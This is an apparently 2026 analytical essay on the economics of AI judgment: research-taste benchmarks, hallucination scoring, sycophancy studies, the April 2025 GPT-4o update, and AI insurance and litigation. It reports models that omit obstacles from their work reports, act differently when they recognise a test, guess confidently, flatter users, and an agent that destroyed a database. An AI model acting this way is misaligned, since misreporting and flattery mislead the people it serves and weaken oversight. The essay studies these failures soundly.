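AI companies also use their own models, and they bear most of the losses when those models show bad judgment. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems and future models. If one of these agents spoils a training run without anyone noticing, the company loses its own computing power and time.

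Good judgment in choosing research experiments saves money directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same separate coding agent always ran them, so a model couldn't score better just by writing better code. The study compared models with the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts.

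Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best expert attempts. It would need about 43 hours of computing to match a result that took the best expert 100 hours. A developer spending $1 billion on such experiments could save more than $560 million if the result held for all of them. Eight tasks are too few to assume that it would, and large training runs may be harder to plan than the tasks in the test. But even a tenth of that saving would pay for a lot of work on better judgment.

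Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because the coding agent stayed the same, the rise came from better choices and conclusions. But developers didn't necessarily fund these improvements separately from general progress.

AI developers have a strong reason to pay for better judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. An AI that wastes most of its experiments would be poorly suited to that research.

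Models do worse at a related kind of judgment that is harder to score, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals and scored their choices against the preferences of experienced people in the field. Humans agree with those preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

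The two results fit Finnveden's argument about feedback. An experiment's result can correct a bad choice, but a research proposal may take years to show its value, and TASTE does not establish which proposal was really better. The comparison is loose, since the tests used different models and one scored them against experts' opinions. Still, it suggests that money alone may be slow to improve a model's judgment of research proposals. A developer can buy more computing to check which experiments were worthwhile, but to improve a model's choice among safety proposals, it needs the time of experienced researchers, who in this study had to discuss their disagreements before they revised their scores.

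Anthropic paid for some of this work. Members of its staff and fellowship programme wrote the TASTE paper, and other developers can learn from the published work. A company concerned only with its own profit might have kept such a benchmark private, although publishing also helps with recruitment and reputation.

### When the instructions run out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put more weight on judgment in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. It uses the document in training. OpenAI made a similar change in October with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), which retired much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more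 capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

One would expect this from companies that want to sell longer assignments. A user can check the instructions for a ten-minute job, but nobody can write instructions for everything that might happen in a week. A model that has learned why backups matter might protect a kind of backup that its training never included.

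The documents are weaker evidence of spending than invoices, since publishing a principle costs much less than training a model to follow it. They also limit how far the companies rely on their models' judgment. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants it to put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. So the company is trying to improve Claude's judgment while also training it to accept human correction in case that improvement fails.

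OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to update 40 price lists and one of the files is missing. If the agent makes up the missing prices, it acts improperly, and the shop will probably find out when a customer complains. If it instead updates the other 39 and reports that it has finished, it avoids that mistake but leaves the shop believing that all 40 lists are correct. This second failure is harder to see, and Akerlof's argument implies that buyers will pay less to prevent it.

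OpenAI's results are consistent with that prediction but don't prove it, because the company may have found improper actions easier to train away than omissions. It also measured and published the omissions, and found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced them. OpenAI therefore spent something on a quality that most customers couldn't have checked for themselves.

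The improvement in workplace behaviour may also be smaller than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

### Caution that costs sales

The buyer's rule is least able to explain purchases that lose the developer money and mostly protect other people. Anthropic has made at least two decisions that seem to fit this description. In the first, it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

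The dispute could cost Anthropic more than its federal contracts. Nolan reported that the company warns investors that other customers may delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September an appeals panel upheld the designation. Some customers may prefer a supplier that refuses such work, so the refusal might earn back part of the lost revenue, but it is still hard to describe as an ordinary investment. The refusal also came from restrictions the company wrote into its terms rather than from its model's judgment, and Anthropic could have sold a model with poor judgment under the same terms.

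Enforcing existing rules also costs money. Anthropic said that customers who broke its policies or terms of service supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. The company's operating profit in the June quarter was less than $1 billion. Some outside experts think that much of this use was distillation, in which a rival asks a model very many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to stop that, so the figure can't be treated as the cost of protecting the public.

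Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company is continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

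Sacra estimates that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year at the end of October, or about $9.2 billion every six weeks. If releasing its next model six weeks late reduced sales by 5 per cent over that period, the company would lose about $460 million in sales. Its computing contracts often require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, although it could use some of that capacity to serve customers during the delay.

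The delay probably gives everyone else little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At an assumed total cost of $460 million, that is about $150 million to $230 million per day. In Gan's model of racing labs, the risk falls much less when one lab slows down than when all of them do, which is one reason to expect a weak effect. But the estimate covers only the postponement, and the benefit could be much larger if Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to fix a serious flaw in how the company trains or protects its models.

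A month earlier, the filing had given little sign of such a step. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that it would not slow its development unilaterally. The six weeks are a small exception to that prediction, and they came after a quarter in which, by his account, Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI. If only competition mattered, that should have made Anthropic less cautious.

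Anthropic's legal structure may be part of the explanation. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters. This structure lets the people in charge accept a lower profit but doesn't require them to. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

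The delay also benefits Anthropic. Better security protects its most valuable property, and better alignment protects the code and research that its own models produce. Announcing the delay five weeks after filing to sell shares supports its reputation as the careful company. So the delay isn't clear evidence against the buyer's rule.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote so much about investors' risks and so little about everyone else's. Form S-1 mostly requires that emphasis, and any company's filing would share it. How AI companies spend their money is more informative than how much they write about risk. Developers pay for foresight that saves computing and for restraint that keeps customers' data safe, because they recover the money. They have less reason to pay for an honest report of a problem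 the customer would never have noticed. Restraint that mainly protects strangers has depended on a few company leaders choosing to bear the cost, and they can change their minds.

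## How tests and users reward guessing and agreement

A high test score helps sell an AI model, and companies use customers' ratings to train the next one. Both the tests and the ratings can reward a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", or flattery over good advice.

### Why guessing pays

AI models sometimes make up plausible false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, when they could admit that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares these models to students sitting an exam. Some false answers start in pretraining, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in other text. If one in five birthdays in the training text appears only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make up at least one in five birthdays after pretraining. Later training could teach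 the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give developers a reason not to do this.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses all 30, gets 6 right and scores 76. The second looks like the better model, although it gave 24 false answers.

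Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is how confident a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right now averages −2.2 points (0.2 − 0.8 × 3). The model that left 30 questions blank still scores 70, and the one that guessed on all 30 scores 4.

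They would also state the threshold in the instructions. A lawyer checking a citation needs more certainty than someone thinking up names for a café, so no single penalty suits everyone. A model that is given the threshold can answer freely when mistakes do little harm and hold back when they do more, and one model could be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, the model whose caution happens to match it has an advantage.

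Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the best-known tests still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contained false statements.

Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, so they know how developers use these tests. But their argument only shows what a developer would do if it cared about nothing except the scores. The scores affect a model's behaviour only if the developer rewards the model in training for the same things the tests reward, and customers who dislike false answers give the developer a reason not to do that.

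### A test that takes points off

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a test that does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models must answer without searching, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because a blank is better than a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a blank or partly right answer earns 0. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. This penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, although the instructions don't state it.

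When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score for leaving every question blank. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, instead of leaving them blank or answering partially. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right, 36 per cent, but guessed much less and had the highest score, 4.8. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability didn't reliably predict how often it would guess, which suggests that developers can improve this part of judgment separately.

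Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports scores of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Gemini 4 Argon. The real improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Models also do about as well on its private questions as on its published ones, so developers don't seem to have trained on the published ones.

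These three models reached similar scores in different ways. The hallucination rate was 4 per cent for Argon, 11 per cent for Carbon and 50 per cent for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's score and rate imply that it got about 65 per cent of the questions right, compared with 58 per cent for Carbon and 48 per cent for Argon. The table shows roughly what the same answers would score under other penalties.

| Model | Wrong answers | No penalty | 1 point off | 3 points off | 9 points off |
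|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Opus 5.5 comes first and Argon last. With 9 points off for each wrong answer, which suits someone who needs to be 90 per cent sure, the order reverses. Opus 5.5 would probably leave more questions blank if it were told about the penalty, so the last two columns may be unfair to it. But a customer who needs to avoid mistakes would choose a different model from the one that tops a conventional test.

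OpenAI's newest model guesses more than the one it replaced. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at 59 per cent, up from 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The new model still took second place on Artificial Analysis' overall index, with 62 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The hallucination rate comes from AA-Omniscience, one of the nine tests in that index. If all nine counted equally, a developer would have to gain nine points on AA-Omniscience to gain one on the index, so it might do better to work on the other eight.

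Some tests of whole jobs now penalise errors too, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. In a set of legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, a piece of work gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis built the current version with Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Harvey has a direct interest in a test that catches made-up cases, because its customers can get into trouble for citing them.

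### Does restraint sell?

The Gemini 4 models would be a good test of whether customers will pay for AI that guesses less, but their launches don't settle the question. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, and the low hallucination rate also earned Google some press, including Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). But Google first released both models only to selected users and at half price, so early sales would reveal little about what the wider market wants.

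Google also set the same standard price for both models, $4 per million tokens (pieces of text) read and $20 per million written, although Carbon scored nine points higher on the overall index and Argon guessed less. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol mainly on professional work, coding, computer use and lower costs. It presumably expected those to sell better than good judgment about when not to answer.

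### Buying by the index

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested how well an index predicts the quality of real work. It gives models jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marks the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. The two were also close on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, with 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

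Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the hand-marked work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the study met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, and a model that overrates its work is unlikely to request help when it needs it. Because Epoch marked the quality of the whole job, its scores don't show how much of the 17-point gap comes from judgment and how much from skill.

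A buyer who relies on index scores could easily choose the wrong model. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $4 a task on Artificial Analysis' tests and Fable 5.2 costs $26.54. Their index scores are similar, so such a buyer would probably pick GPT-6.2 Astra. But Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks. If the same prices applied there, and the value of the work rose in proportion to its score, those points would cost an extra $22.54, which is worth paying if a perfectly done job is worth more than about $133. Fable 5.2 would then be the better buy for a day of a professional's work, but not for summarizing a short email.

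Another buyer might reach the opposite conclusion from a different set of jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. It is safest for a buyer to mark a sample of its own work by hand. A company that spends $100 million a year on AI can easily afford this, but one that spends $500 a year can't, and will probably have to rely on whatever others publish. Studies like Epoch's are a public good and take a long time to produce, so there will probably be fewer than buyers need.

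### Advice that people like

Tests have right answers, but when someone asks an AI model for personal advice, the user's rating may be the only score available. People tend to rate a model more highly when it takes their side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To measure how common it is, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster. In 51 per cent of these cases, on average, the 11 AI models tested said the poster wasn't at fault.

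They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply from an AI model that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's most popular models at the time. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

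In both experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use that model again for similar questions. They also trusted it more, by 6 to 9 per cent depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. The agreement seems to have harmed their judgment. Those who received it were more convinced they had been right, by 62 per cent in the first experiment and 25 per cent in the second, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 and 10 per cent. Yet people described the agreeable model as fair or objective about as often as the critical one, so many probably didn't realise it was flattering them.

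This is an externality as well as a problem for the user. If someone falls out with a friend and a chatbot persuades them not to apologise, the friend is harmed too, but only the user rates the chatbot.

The experiments probably overstate how much people like flattery, because the alternative was so harsh. The researchers instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so its criticism must often have been unfair. People might have liked a balanced adviser as much as the flatterer, or more. They also gave their ratings after a single reply or conversation, and what they said about using the model again may not match what they would do. For example, someone who loses a friend after following bad advice might stop asking for it.

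### The GPT-4o update

Training on such ratings can make a model noticeably more sycophantic, as OpenAI had already seen with the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

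During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model using several signals, such as whether its answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Most of the evidence before the launch favoured the update. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

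By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI then promised to spend more on catching such problems. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give its expert testers more influence, and let some users try new models early and give feedback. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as sycophancy or hallucination, even when users rate the model well. These measures are purchases of judgment in the sense used here, and OpenAI committed to them because a public embarrassment had shown it the harm of going without them.

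Reputational pressure worked quickly in this case because the flattery was obvious and hundreds of millions of people could see it. Milder flattery can last much longer. Cheng and colleagues took the agreeable replies in their first experiment from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024, so five months before the update the model was already siding with people whom others thought were in the wrong.

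### When users complain

Users sometimes punish poor judgment. Several well-known developers and commentators criticised GPT-6.2 Astra as soon as it came out, according to 极客公园. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor, found it very unstable and odd. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks most of the feedback was negative, and that people now have enough artificial intelligence and would like some "artificial wisdom".

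These are the opinions of people who write about AI for a large audience, and Shumer gave his eight minutes after the launch. They don't show that ordinary customers left. Still, they seem to have influenced OpenAI's plans. Sam Altman admitted the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with, and said it would prioritize this in future releases.

The complaints also don't show whether people like a model to admit uncertainty. A company could find out by giving a random group of customers a version that answers "I don't know" more often, then comparing their subscription renewal rate with that of other customers. Businesses that build software on top of a model have a clearer reason to want such a version, because a program can respond to "I don't know" by looking up the answer. If a search costs 10 cents and a wrong answer costs $5 to fix, the model should search unless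 its own answer is at least 98 per cent likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even a model with little knowledge may suit this kind of work if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16 per cent of their questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, one of the lower rates at the time.

People who chat with a model directly may want something else. They might find a model "nice to work with" because it understands what they need and tells them when it is unsure, or just because it is more pleasant. OpenAI intended its GPT-4o update to improve the model's personality, but the update made the model sycophantic.

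## Insurers, courts and governments as buyers of caution

A liability insurer pays when its customer harms somebody else, so it has a financial reason to find out which AI systems are careful and to charge less to cover them. A user has no such incentive when they give a chatbot a thumbs-up for taking their side, even if its answer damages a friendship. Courts can make a company pay for harm it has done, and legislatures can require precautions beforehand. Governments also pay for forecasting for their own use. US intelligence agencies funded some of the best-known research on it, though they adopted little of that research.

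### Turning foresight into a premium

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and uses them to pay the few who have accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for setting premiums for AI agents. The formula multiplies the cost of an accident by the chance of an accident on each job and by the number of jobs. It then adjusts for the agent's safeguards, its industry and the risk of many customers having accidents at once, and divides the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin.

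Suppose a company's agents do 1 million jobs a year, 1 job in 100,000 causes an accident, and each accident costs $20,000. The company can expect 10 accidents a year, for a total loss of $200,000. If the insurer keeps 20 per cent of the premium for costs and profit, and makes no other adjustment, it charges $200,000 ÷ 0.8, or $250,000. An agent that causes half as many accidents would cost $125,000 to insure. That saves 12.5 cents per job, so the company should pay up to that much more per job for the safer agent. A backup check that adds 10 cents to each job and prevents half the accidents would be worth buying even if every accident hurt only strangers, as long as the company was liable for the damage.

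Compulsory insurance could also help with firms too small to pay for the harm they cause, because the premium would reflect the whole loss the policy covers.

But insurance can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. A company with full cover and a fixed premium pays the same $250,000 whatever its agents do. Insurers respond by inspecting customers, making them pay the first part of each loss, setting conditions and refusing some claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He sees the most room for better prevention in catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already push companies to prevent accidents with their own products.

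Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. US malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled their records of claims, worked out which practices were safer, and promoted them. Doctors who adopted the practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and Koyejo's report says many people consider this work a major cause of the decline.

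Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is a less convincing precedent. Insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, but scholars generally doubt that these discounts have made customers much safer. Trout and colleagues respond that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers consistently pay out a smaller share of their premiums than the market does, which they attribute partly to the security controls those insurers require. But an insurer that turned away careless customers would get the same result without making anyone safer.

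### What a test can tell an insurer

An insurer has to measure judgment before it can give a discount for it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that wants to supply the tests, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements. Some concern documents and procedures, such as a plan for when the AI fails. Others concern the agent's behaviour, and the Cloud Security Alliance lists tests for hallucinations and unauthorised tool calls.

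Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks. Only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations. It requires organisations to define and document how they check their systems, so a company with good paperwork could satisfy that requirement even if its agent were badly calibrated. Trout works for AIUC, which their report discloses.

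ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. Even if they had passed every test, the insurer could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate under test conditions was below about 1 in 2,000. If the tests were split equally among the categories, the limit for each category would be about 1 in 140. The company in the premium example has an accident once in 100,000 jobs, and confirming a rate that low would take far more tests.

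The tests are more useful than this suggests, because they simulate attacks and other difficult situations, where a weak agent should fail more often than in ordinary work. Someone still has to estimate how often such situations arise. An insurer with 300 customers of that size would eventually get the answer from claims, since it would see the results of 300 million jobs a year, but by then most of the customers would probably have switched to a newer model.

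The certificate's value also depends on its issuer's independence. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the issuer is a venture-backed start-up, and that the certificate's weight will depend on governance and market acceptance. A certifier that wants more customers has a reason to be lenient. The best argument for combining certification with insurance is that the insurer has reason to object to such leniency, because it pays for the accidents.

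### What insurers cover and exclude

Most insurance for AI accidents gives no discount for good judgment, because the policies never mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and Trout and colleagues say it accounted for over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. A company with a careful agent may therefore pay as much as one with a reckless agent.

Insurers have begun to remove this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only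 personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

The standard definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code, whether its judgment is good or bad. An exclusion can still encourage caution, because a company with plenty of money now has to pay for its own accidents. But a company with little money can go bankrupt instead, leaving its victims with less than an insurer would have paid them.

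An exclusion also can't influence a company that hasn't noticed it. Erin Kenneally, interviewed for Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, says most companies have no AI-specific policy and insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, so she has a financial interest in the gap in coverage.

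Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, a large insurer, says its cyber policies still pay when AI leads to an ordinary cyber incident. But most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins. An agent may cause a large loss without any security event if it destroys a database using access its owner gave it, as happened at PocketOS.

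Several insurers now sell cover written for AI. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose policies cover risks such as hallucinations and models that perform worse than expected. Limits reach $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times too low for the largest business users. In a survey they cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they were willing to pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for cover against generative AI risks, but their answers did not commit them to paying it.

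Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A business like this pays when it lets a harmful action through, so it has a strong reason to predict harm well. It has a weaker reason to avoid blocking useful work, because the customer bears that loss and the business suffers only if the customer switches to another supplier.

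### When everyone has the same accident

Pooling works when accidents happen independently. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in a year, expects to pay $20 million. If the accidents are independent, it will pay between $16 million and $24 million in about 19 years out of 20, so it can set a premium with some confidence.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it hits them all in the same year. The expected payment is still $20 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $2 billion in a year when the flaw hits, so it has to keep $2 billion available. If that capital costs 5 per cent a year, the insurer pays $100 million a year for it, five times the expected losses. Most of each premium then pays for capital, and one customer's caution hardly changes how much capital the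 insurer needs.

The AI market resembles the second case in one respect, since three developers supply the models for more than 80 per cent of business use. Lyons describes how one mistake can also lead to thousands of identical claims within a single company, when a badly adjusted AI inspection system passes a whole production run.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that originate in the underlying model, including its hallucinations. This would protect insurers from a year with $2 billion in losses, but much of the model's judgment would no longer affect the premium. A customer could earn a discount for filters, logs and human checks, but not for choosing a better-calibrated model. Customers would still suffer from their model's mistakes, so they would have a reason to choose carefully, but like any buyer they would have difficulty telling models apart. The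 exclusion would also cause disputes, because without detailed records nobody can tell whether the model or the software around it caused an accident.

The report expects almost no private cover for disasters that cost more than about $50 billion. It suggests drawing on the US nuclear power system, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. If AI companies had to pay for one another's disasters, each would want to inspect the others. Trout favours a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a jointly owned insurer. He thinks this is unlikely to happen without such a law. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurer that only it owned, since the developer would then be checking itself.

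### What lawsuits penalise

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

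The complaints describe bad judgment, since a model that predicted these harms should have declined or changed course. But a company accused of misleading the public can respond by improving its product or by promising less. If a safer model cost $100 million and a frank warning cost $1 million in lost sales, a case about advertising alone would give the company a reason to choose the warning. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm, and a warning may not be enough if the courts make it pay for the harm itself.

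The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later in October that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

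The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, and the two standards create different incentives. The ban on deception rewards accurate advertising. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC could therefore act against a product that causes such harm even if its developer made no promises about it.

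Negligence law comes even closer to rewarding judgment. US courts can weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented, as an AI agent should before it runs a risky command. Trout and colleagues expect that a safety certificate will almost never settle such a case by itself, so a company can't rely on its documents alone. However, courts judge the company's foresight, and the model's only indirectly.

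Liability can also discourage companies from learning about their models. A thorough investigation of an accident may give the next plaintiff evidence of negligence. According to the report, companies sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for this reason. A developer that never tests for a danger has less evidence to hand over in court, although a court might consider the failure to test negligent.

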